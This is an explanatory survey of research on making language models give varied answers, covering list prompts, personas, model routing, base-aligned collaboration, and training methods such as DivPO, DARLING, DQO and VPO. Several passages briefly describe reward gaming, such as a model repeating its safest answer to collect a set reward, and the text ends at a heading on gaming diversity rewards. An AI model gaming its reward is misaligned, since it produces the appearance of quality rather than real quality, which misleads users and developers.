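A longer list gives the user more to choose from, but the answers in it tend to be worse. Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers to each request from 18 open models by asking for one, two or all possible answers per reply. On real user requests, with a randomly chosen model for each, the trade-off looked like this:

| Answers requested per reply | Distinct answers among 50 | Average quality out of 10 |
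|---|---|---|
| One | 13.7 | 4.9 |
| Two | 18.3 | 4.5 |
| All possible | 27.8 | 3.7 |

On NoveltyBench's curated prompts, answers were on average about two thirds shorter when the model was asked for all of them at once than when it was asked for one. Quality also fell and became more erratic toward the end of a list. The first few answers are therefore usually better than the list's average, though a good one can still appear late.

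Some of this loss may come from the list format. Asking for a list of fifty encourages one-line answers, which suit baby names or titles but not condolence notes. Users who want a long text could ask for five one-line ideas and have the model develop the one they like. They would have less to read, but none of these experiments tested whether people choose well from one-line descriptions.

Separately generated lists also overlap. Liu and colleagues asked several newer models for all possible answers, again repeating the request until they had 50. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave about seven answers per reply and GPT-5.4 slightly more, but only 24 and 27 of the 50 answers, respectively, were distinct. A user who wants more answers after reading one list is therefore better off asking in the same conversation, where the model's context includes the earlier list.

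Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off with poems. As the number per reply increased from 1 to 20, diversity rose and quality fell, both for plain lists and for verbalized sampling. They mostly used five per reply and made several requests when they needed more.

### The cost in time

Five full-length answers take about five times as much computation to generate as one, whether the model writes them separately or in one reply, but the waiting time differs. A service can generate independent samples at the same time, so if one answer takes three seconds, five may also take about three seconds with enough hardware. A list of five takes about fifteen seconds because the model writes the answers in order. The user can start reading the first answer while the model writes the second, unless the software waits for the whole reply before displaying it.

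Asking for a list can save some computation when a model reasons before answering. Troshin and colleagues point out that for a list, the model reasons once and then writes all its solutions, while separate requests require it to reason each time.

Follow-up requests are the slowest way to collect a full set because each has to wait for the previous answer. The model also has to process a longer conversation each time. With eight answers of 300 tokens each, the seven follow-ups include a total of 8,400 tokens of earlier answers, although software can often store and reuse part of the computation for them.

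But a user who likes the first answer doesn't have to ask for a second. Many people in the five-country survey preferred the default answer, and with follow-up requests they would not have had to read the other three. Others, however, might have settled for the first answer without learning that they would have preferred another.

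## Varying the perspective or the model behind each answer

If a user asks for several answers without saying how they should differ, the model may vary only details such as a character's name. Users and developers can influence the differences by asking for answers that reflect different values, giving each answer its own persona or language, or using more than one model.

### Four answers with different values

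In negatively correlated sampling, including one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. Suppose a quarter of a model's condolence notes mention faith. If two notes are sampled independently, both mention it 6 per cent of the time, and at least one does so 44 per cent of the time. If each note still mentions faith a quarter of the time but the two never both do, 50 per cent of pairs contain a note that mentions it.

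A prompt can produce a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the survey of 15,000 people, asked models in a single request for "four responses that represent diverse values", without naming any values. With GPT-4o as the judge, four independent samples included a response that leaned towards traditional values for 15 per cent of the survey's everyday requests, and one that leaned towards survival values for 30 per cent. The new prompt raised these figures to 60 and 53 per cent without lowering the figures for the opposite values.

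Removing the overlap within each set can't explain gains this large. Doing so helps most when a response has a 25 per cent chance of being the wanted kind on some requests and no chance on the others, and even then it could raise coverage only from 15 to 22 per cent, or from 30 to 44. The prompt must also have made traditional and survival responses more common, which supports the researchers' view that models can write such responses but rarely do so by default.

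One of their examples is the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" GPT-4o's replies, in paraphrase, changed as follows:

| Four independent samples | One request for diverse values |
|---|---|
| Agrees, and asks whether the user has a topic in mind | Agrees, and suggests the user may need a break or some company |
| Agrees, and asks what the user is putting off | Offers to talk through the unfinished task instead |
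| Agrees, and says procrastination happens to everyone | Suggests five minutes of work, since chatting may be another delay |
| Agrees, and says talking about the task may help | Agrees, and says life isn't all about productivity |

The first set gives the user almost no choice, while the second includes both company and a push to get back to work. Qwen2.5-72B's replies changed much less. All four new ones agreed to chat and treated a break as a good thing.

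The comparison is with independent samples, so it doesn't show how much a plain request for four different answers would have achieved. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured coverage on only two broad dimensions of value. When they later collected preferences from 3,603 people, they opened each conversation with three responses written this way and one default response. A chat product could copy that arrangement, since many people in the survey liked the default best.

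### Five ways to ask for a better metaphor

Many users would try something simpler and ask for a more original answer. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, the re-examination of the Artificial Hivemind study, compared a plain request for a metaphor with five rewordings:

- a request for a "creative" metaphor
- a request for an original, memorable metaphor that avoids clichés
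- a request to draw on an unexpected domain, with bonus points for originality
- a persona, in which the model is a poet known for startling imagery
- an instruction to consider what most language models would write and then do something else.

Fifteen models answered each version 50 times for each of 12 topics. The researchers measured variety partly by effective rank, which estimates how many directions the embeddings of the answers spread in. If $\lambda_i$ is the share of the variation that lies in direction $i$, then

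$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

Variation split equally between two directions gives an effective rank of 2, while a split of 90 to 10 gives about 1.4. A language model also sorted the answers by core idea, and applying the same formula to the share of answers with each idea gives an effective number of ideas.

| Measure | Plain request | Strongest rewordings |
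|---|---|---|
| Effective rank within one model | 17.4 | 28.9 (poet) |
| Commonest idea's share of classifiable answers | 0.48 | 0.34 to 0.35 |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.97 to 3.99 |
| Share of answers with no classifiable idea | 0.20 | 0.39 to 0.45 |

The poet persona raised effective rank by 66 per cent, but the rise in the number of ideas was not statistically significant. The number of ideas matters most to someone choosing a metaphor. Effective rank can rise because the answers use more varied words and sentence structures, even if they still compare time to a river. It helps if the most common metaphor appears less often, because a user is less likely to read it four times in a row. But a person who dislikes all the usual comparisons needs a new one, and the experiment doesn't establish that rewording produces one.

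The test doesn't rule out a modest increase in variety either, since it covered only 12 topics and could easily miss one. The strongest rewordings also produced about twice as many unclassifiable answers as the plain request, and those answers might contain fresh ideas or muddled ones. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't settle whether the reworded prompts produced better or worse metaphors.

### A random string, another language or a short plan

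Asking for a random or unusual answer often fails because the model tends to give the same unusual answer each time. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) instead have the model write a random string of characters and use it to make the choice. The model might list four ideas, numbered from zero, then add up the characters' numerical codes, divide by four and take the idea whose number matches the remainder. For the string "k7Qz", the codes add up to 365, which leaves a remainder of 1, so the model develops the second idea.

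Language models don't write perfectly random strings, but the arithmetic can cancel most of the bias. Suppose there are $M$ options, where $M$ is prime, and the characters are independent. If each character's remainder has a distribution at distance $d$ from uniform, Misaki and Akiba prove that the distance of the final choice from uniform is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{M-1}}{2}\,(2d)^n$$

for a string of $n$ characters. With five options, ten characters and $d = 0.3$, the bound is 0.006, so the model would choose each option almost exactly a fifth of the time. The cancellation fails if the model takes a shortcut, such as using only the first character.

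This method raised DeepSeek-R1's count of distinct answers among eight from 4.70 to 6.19 on NoveltyBench's curated prompts and from 3.39 to 5.25 on its real ones. The ordinary prompt already included a request for diversity. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 without the string gave 5.57 on the curated prompts, so the method's advantage over a higher temperature is smaller. But it also works with models that don't let the user set the temperature, and a service can generate all the answers at once. Answers can still repeat, since four random picks from ten equally likely ideas contain 3.4 different ones on average. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often can't carry out the steps, and the choice is still limited to ideas the model can generate.

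Prompting in several languages is another way to vary the starting point. *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that turns one English request into several, each in a different language and with cultural details such as a name and birthplace, then translates the answers back into English. In one test, GPT-4o chose among four explanations for agreeing or disagreeing with a contested social norm, such as whether people should feel obliged to attend family reunions. On a scale from 0 (every answer the same) to 1 (maximum spread), three English paraphrases scored 0.079, while versions in English, Chinese and Japanese scored 0.300. English prompts with only the cultural details added scored 0.280, so most of the gain didn't depend on translation.

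Translation helped more with accuracy. When the researchers asked for people in various professions and checked a sample of the Chinese names, 87.6 per cent of those from Chinese prompts belonged to real people in the stated profession, compared with 73.3 per cent of those from English prompts with the same brief cultural cue. Invented names add variety to a list of recommendations but don't give the user any more real options.

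*Intent Factored Generation* (Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) splits the writing into two steps. The model first writes a few keywords or a short summary at a high temperature, then writes the full answer at a lower one. Changing a single keyword can change the whole answer. A condolence note might start from "garden, laughter" in one sample and "meals, childcare" in another. The lower temperature in the second step prevents the misspellings and broken sentences that high temperatures cause in longer text.

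Their clearest figures come from programming, where the plans were comments inside the code. With ten attempts at each of 182 problems, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B solved 55 with the method and 48 without it. With one attempt, it solved 30 with the method and 34 without it. The method therefore slightly hurts a user who reads one answer and helps one who can test ten, much as Cai and Zheng's theory would suggest. However, a program can check code automatically, which isn't possible for writing such as a condolence note.

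### Whether a persona changes more than the style

A persona can change an answer's content or only its voice. A pirate and a professor might recommend the same car in very different words, which would give the user two near-duplicates.

Multiple-choice questions help to separate changes in judgement from changes in style, because a model that picks from fixed options can't vary its style. In the test of social norms, Wang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o random personas with different professions and personalities. The spread of its choices rose from 0.079 to 0.166, so the personas changed some of its judgements. However, raising the temperature to 1.3 increased the spread nearly as much, to 0.161.

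Random personas may simply be too similar. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, choose the whole set together. One of their methods looks for the set $S$ whose two closest members are as far apart as possible:

$$\max_{S}\ \min_{p \ne p' \in S} d(p, p')$$

where $d$ is the distance between the embeddings of two persona descriptions. Another method first creates more extreme personas. A language model rewrites the ones that already stand apart from the rest, and the program keeps new versions that are more isolated still.

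Moon and colleagues used these evolved personas with Gemma 4 31B on a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, such as a tin can. Compared with the plain request, the personas raised the diversity of the responses by 78.8 per cent and their flexibility by 49.5 per cent. Flexibility usually refers to how many different categories of use someone thinks of, so the increase in flexibility is better evidence of new content than a change in embeddings alone. A language model judged the responses. Moon and colleagues don't assume that personas far apart in embedding will always produce answers that are far apart.

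Personas can also differ in temperament rather than background. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, used 32 personality profiles, one for each combination of high and low scores on five traits. With neutral prompts, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all produced less varied stories, slogans and uses for objects than people did. Mixing the profiles could bring the models closer to the human level. But they measured variety across a large population of outputs, and someone choosing among four answers would see only four of the 32 profiles.

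### Stereotypes and the choice of what varies

A persona based on nationality, religion or age can reduce a group to a stereotype. Wang and colleagues cite earlier researchers who warned that language models can misrepresent identity groups and flatten the differences within them. If a user asks for a Catholic's view of a family dispute, the model may give a single stock opinion, although Catholics disagree about families as much as other people do. In the five-country survey, most of the variation in people's preferences was within countries, so a set with one "French" answer and one "Indian" answer could leave out the disagreement that matters most to a French user.

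It is often safer to describe the difference directly than to invent a character to write each answer. For example, a user can ask for one condolence note that mentions faith and another that offers practical help. This also makes the alternatives clearer.

But someone has to decide how the answers should differ. Zhang and colleagues asked for diverse values and left the choice to the model. GPT-4o's replies to the procrastinating user sensibly contrasted rest with productivity, but they could equally have varied between serious and playful. A dimension that a developer chooses in advance may have little to do with the request. Moon and colleagues deliberately use the same personas for every task, so some of the differences between them will probably be irrelevant to any given user.

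The user knows most about what matters in an answer, but may not have worked it out before asking. Someone who can already ask for a note with and without religious content has identified one of the differences that a varied set of answers is supposed to reveal. A reasonable compromise would be for the model to suggest a few ways the answers could differ, such as tone, length or religious content, and let the user pick one before it writes anything in full. None of these experiments tested this approach.

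### Choosing a model for each request

Asking a second model adds less variety than one might expect, because different models' answers are often similar. But a model that gives varied answers to one request may repeat itself on another. Liu and colleagues, who compared 18 open models, also looked for requests on which one model's distinct answers had a total quality score at least 5 per cent higher than any other model's. About 30 per cent of the real requests from NoveltyBench had no such model. On the rest, the top-scoring model varied, and more than five models each scored highest on at least 5 per cent of the requests.

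They therefore trained a router, a program that reads a request and predicts which model will give the best set of answers. For each of the 18 models, a small neural network uses that model's internal representation of the request to estimate the chance that its answers will be the best set. The router sends the request to the model with the highest estimate, without generating answers from all of them.

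| Method | Distinct answers among 50 | Average quality out of 10 | Share of the best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random model for each request | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |
| Best single model | 42.6 | 3.0 | 23.8% |
| Router, one model | 38.1 | 3.6 | 26.3% |
| Router, two models | 38.4 | 3.8 | 26.7% |
| Perfect choice of one model | 38.8 | 4.5 | 33.0% |

The best single model was one of the smallest, a version of OLMo 2 with about a billion parameters. It gave the most distinct answers, but they were the worst on average. The router's answers were less varied but better, and it achieved about a quarter of the improvement possible with a perfect choice of model. Splitting the 50 answers between two models added little.

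The router took two to three times as long as the best single model, mostly because it often picked larger models. Liu and colleagues trained it on prompts that ask for all possible answers. On prompts that ask for one answer at a time, the same router scored 14.8 per cent, while always using the best single model scored 18.5 per cent. A chat product that lets users both regenerate an answer and request a list would probably need a separate router for each.

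All these scores are for sets of 50 answers, which few people would read. The model that is best at supplying 50 short answers may not be the best at supplying four good ones, so the results are more relevant to a program that collects many candidates and shows the user a selection.

### Letting a base model choose some of the words

Base models give more varied answers than aligned models, but their answers score lower on quality. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per request from the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 8B. The base version gave 8.13 distinct answers with an average reward-model score of 1.28, while the aligned version gave 2.58 with an average score of 7.62.

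BACo generates each response with a base model and an aligned model, choosing which one supplies each token. In the version that performed best, the aligned model takes over whenever its most likely next token is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the choice depends on the probability of the base model's most likely token. If that probability is below a threshold, several continuations are plausible, and the base model supplies the token. If it is above the threshold, the aligned model does.

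Suppose a user asks for a summer destination in the United States. The base model is likely to be uncertain at the name of the place, so it supplies the name, and the aligned model can then help turn it into a fluent recommendation. A higher threshold lets the base model supply more of the words and makes the answers more varied, so a product could let users adjust the threshold with a slider. In practice, the base model contributed most near the beginning of a response. That may be useful, because Fortier and colleagues found that an assistant-like opening was enough to make a base model's metaphors less varied.

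Wang and colleagues tested three kinds of open-ended task, using many pairs of diversity and quality measures. They report a joint improvement of 21.3 per cent over the strongest alternative that needed no further training. Switching between models at random also increased the variety of words, but did much worse than the uncertainty-based rules on some measures of meaning. Pairing two aligned models barely helped, which suggests that the base model supplies most of the useful variety.

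Four expert annotators compared BACo with the aligned model alone:

| Human judgement | NoveltyBench | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Quality out of 5, aligned model | 2.83 | 3.44 |
| Quality out of 5, BACo | 4.04 | 3.83 |
| BACo's set had more varied content | 77% | 58% |
| BACo's set was more creative | 80% | 62% |

The higher quality ratings are surprising and may partly reflect how the researchers set up the comparison. The two systems had nearly equal automatic quality scores of 5.93 and 5.85, well below the 7.62 the aligned model scored at its default settings in the earlier test. The prompts may explain some of that difference, but the aligned model may also have been run at a setting that worsened its answers. The ratings therefore don't establish that people would prefer BACo to an aligned model in ordinary use.

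Much of the repetition also remained. Wang and colleagues tested the larger Llama 3.1 70B on requests from the Artificial Hivemind study, with a threshold chosen so that BACo matched the quality of min-p sampling. About 15 per cent of BACo's results had a similarity below 0.6, compared with 8 per cent for min-p and 5 per cent for top-p. When they raised the threshold further, one of the models sometimes ended the response too early. Software can detect very short responses and generate them again with a little extra computation.

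BACo needs no new training, but the service has to run a base model alongside the aligned one. Users of closed chatbots usually can't access the base model, so they would depend on the developer to offer it. The developer would also have to check the combined output for safety, since the base model hasn't been tuned to refuse harmful requests.

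## Training models to give distinct answers

Prompts and sampling methods have to work with the probabilities a model already has. Training can change those probabilities, so that someone who presses the regenerate button gets a different answer without having to prompt for it. Ordinary preference tuning scores each response without considering the model's other responses, so a response doesn't lose points if the others are copies of it. Several research groups have therefore changed the training to take the other responses into account.

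### Preferring the rarest good answer

To make the pairs of responses that DPO learns from, developers commonly sample several responses from the model, score them with a reward model, and match the best with the worst. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, kept the training step and changed only the choice of pairs. For each prompt, their method, DivPO, does the following:

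1. It samples a pool of responses from the model.
2. A reward model scores each response.
3. Responses near the top of the pool's score range form a good group, and those near the bottom form a poor group. A threshold sets how near they must be.
4. The rarest response in the good group becomes the preferred one, and the commonest response in the poor group becomes the rejected one.

Suppose the pool consists of four condolence notes:

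| Note | Score | How often the model writes this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses sorrow in general terms | 9 | 50% |
| Offers to cook meals | 8 | 4% |
| Explains that everything happens for a reason | 3 | 12% |
| Jokes about the funeral | 2 | 1% |

The scores span 7 points, so a 30 per cent threshold is 2.1 points. The good group contains notes that score at least 6.9, and the poor group those that score at most 4.1. Ordinary DPO would prefer the general note to the joke, which would make the most common note even more common. DivPO prefers the offer of meals to the platitude. The general note isn't in DivPO's pair, so this example neither rewards nor penalises it directly. With a threshold of zero, DivPO is the same as DPO.

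Lanchantin and colleagues tried three measures of a response's rarity: the probability the model assigns it, how often its words occur in the group, and another language model's judgement. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small aligned model from Meta. The first task was to generate random people, each with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation. GPT-4o, given the same request 10,000 times, produced only about 255 first names and 38 occupations.

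| Model | Different values per 100 valid answers | Answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.1 | 45.5% |
| After DPO | 8.5 | 99.99% |
| After DivPO | 54.1 | 99.8% |

The first column of figures averages the three attributes. Both trained versions sampled new responses throughout training. A separate reward model gave all three models nearly the same quality score. DivPO's rate is more than six times DPO's. The paper's abstract reports this difference, in percentage points, as a 45.6 per cent improvement. But the researchers trained and tested on the same single prompt, so the result can't show whether the model would vary its answers to other requests.

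The story experiments used 5,000 titles for training and 1,000 new ones for testing. For each title, the model had to list five words that could appear in the story. Over 16 responses per title, DivPO with a threshold of 30 per cent produced 74.6 per cent more distinct words than DPO, with a quality score 6.4 per cent lower. The original Llama model then wrote one-paragraph stories from the word lists. The stories based on DivPO's lists contained only 15 per cent more distinct words than those based on DPO's, and their quality score was about 2 per cent lower. Counting distinct words doesn't show whether the plots differed.

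### Scoring each response against the others

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced DARLING, which changes the score by multiplying each response's quality by the share of the other responses that differ from it. They trained a classifier on the human labels from NoveltyBench to identify which responses differ, so the reward uses much the same test of functional equivalence as the benchmark.

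Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from only two of the other three jokes, so its reward is 2/3 of its quality score. The remaining jokes get their full quality score as the reward. If the repeated jokes each have a quality score of 0.9, each gets a reward of 0.6, which is less than a distinct joke with a score of 0.7 would get but more than one with a score of 0.5 would.

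Li and colleagues trained on 10,000 prompts from WildChat and compared several methods on the same tests:

| Model | Distinct answers, NoveltyBench | Quality, AlpacaEval | Creative writing, EQ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.28 | 31.9% | 636 |
| After GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 659 |
| After DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% | 639 |
| After DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 905 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 2.95 | 44.6% | 737 |
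| After GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% | 1261 |
| After DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% | 1531 |

AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4o prefers a model's answer to a reference answer, adjusted for length. EQ-Bench is a rating based on comparisons judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the small model, GRPO more than halved the number of distinct answers, while DARLING kept it close to the starting level and improved quality more. In the large model, which repeated itself more before training, DARLING added about 1.3 distinct answers.

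In the small model, much of DARLING's benefit depended on combining its diversity reward with a change to how GRPO scales scores. GRPO normally divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, so when all the responses are about equally good, tiny scoring errors count as much as real differences in quality. DARLING produced only 3.35 distinct answers with this step and 5.49 without it. Removing the step from GRPO without the diversity reward made little difference (2.08 to 2.28).

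The NoveltyBench figures probably overstate DARLING's performance somewhat, because its classifier learned from the benchmark's own labels and its training prompts come from the same collection as most of the benchmark's prompts. This problem affects the EQ-Bench gains less. Among models with similar ratings, the small DARLING model did best on originality and avoiding clichés.

In one of the printed examples, a user asks for the name of one shop for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The original 70B model answers "Amazon" four times. After training with DARLING, it recommends Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, giving the user three shops to consider. But it adds a sentence or more of reasons to every answer, despite the user's request. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because the reasons differ, though someone who only wants to know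 where to shop would learn little from the second.

### Rewarding the spread of a whole group

A yes-or-no classifier treats two slightly different answers and two completely different ones alike. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, instead measured the spread of a group's embeddings. Their method, DQO, puts the similarities between all the responses into a matrix $L$ and uses its determinant, which is the squared volume of the shape that the embedding vectors span. For two responses with vectors of length 1 and similarity $s$,

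$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & s \\ s & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 - s^2$$

A similarity of 0.9 gives 0.19, a similarity of 0.7 gives 0.51, and two identical responses give 0.

The determinant has an advantage over the average distance when there are more than two responses. Suppose a set of four contains two copies of one answer and two copies of a very different one. Four of the six pairs are far apart, so the average distance is high, although the user has only two distinct answers to choose from. The determinant is zero because the set contains exact copies.

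DQO adds the logarithm of the determinant, its diversity measure, to the quality scores. When the determinant is near zero, its logarithm is a large negative number, which makes training unstable. Chen and colleagues therefore add 1 to each entry on the matrix's diagonal. For two responses, the diversity term becomes $\log(4 - s^2)$, which is 1.10 for identical responses, 1.16 at a similarity of 0.9, 1.26 at 0.7 and 1.39 at zero. This makes the penalty for near-duplicates much milder than the plain determinant suggests. DQO also credits each response only with what it adds to the rest of the group.

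In a small demonstration, the researchers asked differently trained models to recommend a city 100 times. From the resulting frequencies, one can calculate how many different cities a user would see in four answers:

| Training | Most common recommendations out of 100 | Different cities in four answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 1.1 |
| DQO with average distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37 | 2.3 |
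| DQO with the determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19 | 2.6 |

The determinant produced 11 cities in all and the average distance produced four, but someone who reads four answers would hardly notice the difference. Most of the benefit to that person came from having any diversity reward.

The main experiments used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. On Dolly, a set of general instructions, the average reward-model score of a single response rose from 5.65 with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to 5.92 with DQO. The score of the best of ten responses rose from 8.39 to 8.74, and the share of four-word sequences that were distinct rose from 0.64 to 0.69. A simpler method that gives extra reward to unlikely responses did nearly as well on Dolly, with 8.50 for the best of ten and 0.70 for distinct sequences. But on grade-school mathematics, it solved only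 80.4 per cent of problems within ten attempts, compared with 91.2 per cent for DQO and 87.9 per cent for GRPO.

Chen and colleagues also had people compare sets of four responses, which is close to what a user would see. People rated DQO's set as more varied than the ordinary model's on 17 of 18 prompts, and as equally varied on the other. The scores were mostly between 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 means a complete preference for DQO, so the difference was visible but usually not dramatic.

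Creative preference optimisation trains models on people's answers instead of the models' own samples. In *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 200,000 responses to psychological tests of creativity, each rated by at least two people, and made about 42,000 preference pairs from the English ones. They then weighted each pair in DPO by how diverse, novel, surprising and good the preferred response was. Versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B trained this way gave more novel, diverse and surprising answers than the same models after ordinary DPO, and the quality stayed high. Because the preferred answers came from many people, the models could learn from ideas they would rarely have produced themselves, which isn't possible with a method that only reweights a model's own samples.

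### Rewarding a good set within one reply

All these methods leave the model to write each response separately, so two samples can still coincide. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to write several answers in one reply and rewarded the reply as a whole. If $A$ is the set of $K$ answers and $\mathcal{Y}^*$ is the set of correct ones, the reward is

$$R(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i \in \mathcal{Y}^*]$$

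which is simply the number of correct answers. A separate rule requires the answers to be different, because otherwise the model could collect the full reward by repeating its safest answer.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers. In one task, the model was given a patient's details and symptoms and had to list plausible diagnoses, several of which could count as correct.

| Method | Score for correct diagnoses | Share of answers that differ | Tokens for three answers | First answer correct |
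|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for one answer, sampled three times | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1,191 | 50% |
| Trained for one answer, asked for three | 0.67 | 0.99 | 695 | 42% |
| Trained for three answers | 0.79 | 1.00 | 677 | 42% |

Asking for a list was enough to remove nearly all the repetition, as in the experiments with prompts. Training made more of the different answers correct, but the first answer was correct less often than a single answer from the ordinary model. A person who stops reading after the first diagnosis would therefore do better with the ordinary model. On short programming problems, however, multi-answer training raised the accuracy of the first answer from 29 to 49 per cent.

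Puri and colleagues also trained a version that states its confidence in each answer, for example 0.40 for tuberculosis and 0.30 each for pneumonia and bronchitis. The reward subtracts the average of $(q_i - c_i)^2$, where $q_i$ is the stated confidence and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. This penalty is smallest on average when the confidence equals the real chance of being correct. On the medical task, the average gap between the stated confidence in the first answer and its actual accuracy fell from 16 percentage points to 1. These confidences can therefore be read as chances of being correct, unlike the probabilities from verbalized sampling. But on trivia questions with missing information, the model tended to make its confidences add up to 1, even though fewer than 30 per cent of its sets contained the right answer.

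This reward needs a list of correct answers, which doesn't exist for condolence notes or metaphors. If a program only added up the reward-model scores of the answers in a set, the set with the highest total would consist of slight variations on whatever the reward model scores highest.

### Several aims in place of one score

In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) found a related problem even on tasks with checkable answers. When they trained models to write several answers but scored them all with one fixed reward, the diversity of the answers stopped increasing early in training. With its earlier answers in context, the model could write a different one, but the reward did little to encourage this.

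Their method, VPO, uses the fact that a reward often has several components, such as the separate tests that a program must pass. It draws random weights for the components, finds the best answer in the set under those weights, and averages over many draws:

$$R(S) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\max_{y \in S}\, w \cdot r(x, y)\Big]$$

where $S$ is the set of answers, $r(x,y)$ lists the component scores of answer $y$, and $w$ holds the weights, which add up to 1.

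Suppose a reward has one component for warmth and one for practical help. A balanced condolence note scores 0.7 on both, a warm note scores 1.0 and 0.2, and a practical note scores 0.2 and 1.0. With fixed equal weights, the balanced note gets a reward of 0.7 and the others get 0.6, so training favours the balanced note. Now suppose the weights are random and a set of two notes is rewarded for whichever note scores higher under those weights. Two balanced notes still get 0.7, but a warm note and a practical note together average 0.8, because at least one of them does well under most weights. Rewarding the set therefore favours the pair that gives the user a real choice.

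Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models on four tasks: answering questions using several documents (MuSiQue), finding a route through a maze, identifying people and things from a chain of clues (EUREQA), and calling software tools (ToolRL). The table gives the score of the best of 3 or 30 answers, measured with the same fixed reward used in GRPO training. The "Best-of-k" method trains directly for the best of several independent answers.

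| Task | GRPO, 3 | Best-of-k, 3 | VPO, 3 | GRPO, 30 | Best-of-k, 30 | VPO, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.711 | 0.757 | 0.742 | 0.728 | 0.802 | 0.832 |
| Maze | 0.432 | 0.526 | 0.512 | 0.432 | 0.577 | 0.593 |
| EUREQA | 0.212 | 0.206 | 0.213 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.279 |
| ToolRL | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.897 | 0.925 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

With 30 answers, VPO was best or nearly best on every task. With three, which is closer to the number a person would read, best-of-k training did better than VPO on three of the four tasks. However, the researchers drew those three answers at random from the 30, so the table doesn't show how well the three answers in a single VPO reply complement each other. In the maze, the original model without any of this training scored 0.714 with 30 attempts, higher than every trained version, although it did much worse with three.

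Diversity doesn't explain every result either. On MuSiQue, the final answers from the model trained with one fixed reward had more varied component scores than VPO's (0.814 versus 0.587), yet its best of 30 was much worse. Different mistakes also produce different component scores, so a varied pool is useful only if some of the answers are good.

The most discouraging result for ordinary chat is that VPO did no better than methods with one score on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used a reward model with five scores, but these rose and fell nearly together, so changing their weights hardly changed which answer was best. To use VPO for condolence notes, a developer would need rewards that favor different answers, perhaps one for each of several kinds of user. PALM's portfolios of models have the same limitation.

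### Variety on request

A model trained to give several answers can be worse at giving one, as Cai and Zheng's theory suggests and the medical results show. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents MoDA, a method designed to avoid this conflict by making variety an optional setting that a product can switch on.

During training, MoDA has the model answer each prompt in six numbered roles, set by a short instruction before the prompt such as "You are role 3". Each answer receives a diversity reward equal to half the embedding distance to its nearest neighbour in the group. The role numbers have no meaning at first, but the reward trains the model to give different answers in different roles. To get a varied set, a service sends the same prompt with different role numbers and can generate all the answers at the same time. To get a single answer, the service leaves out the role number.

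When asked for a shade of blue 100 times, Qwen3-8B named 18 different shades before this training and 40 afterwards. Adding role numbers without the training had much less effect. Without a role number, the trained model averaged 73.2 per cent accuracy on seven general tests, compared with 62.9 before, so training for this kind of variety didn't make single answers less accurate.

Another approach teaches the model to choose a subject before it writes. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) labelled pretraining documents with short descriptions, such as "family relationships" for the topic and "departure" for the action. In supervised fine-tuning, the responses also came with descriptions, but the model was not trained to predict the descriptions. It could therefore learn how to write a helpful response about a given subject without learning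 the narrower range of subjects in the fine-tuning data. When someone makes a request, the model writes a description and then a response that matches it.

The loss of diversity was up to six times smaller than with ordinary fine-tuning. For stories, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85 per cent of the gap with its base model. These results support the earlier evidence that supervised fine-tuning causes much of the narrowing. However, a developer has to add the descriptions during pretraining, the most expensive stage, whereas DivPO and DARLING start from a finished model.

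If a developer knows how often each answer should appear, it can train towards those frequencies directly. Lanchantin and colleagues mention earlier work that did this for tasks with a known ideal distribution. Such training can minimise

$$-\sum_i q_i \log p_i$$

where $q_i$ is the desired probability of answer $i$ and $p_i$ is the model's. The sum is smallest when the two distributions are equal. For a fair die, the target is one sixth for each number, so a model that usually rolls a 4 learns to do so less often. The same formula can also remove unwanted variety. If a question has one right answer, that answer's target is 100 per cent, and training makes every alternative less likely. But nobody knows what share of condolence notes ought to mention faith, so the method suits dice better than letters.

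### How models game a diversity reward

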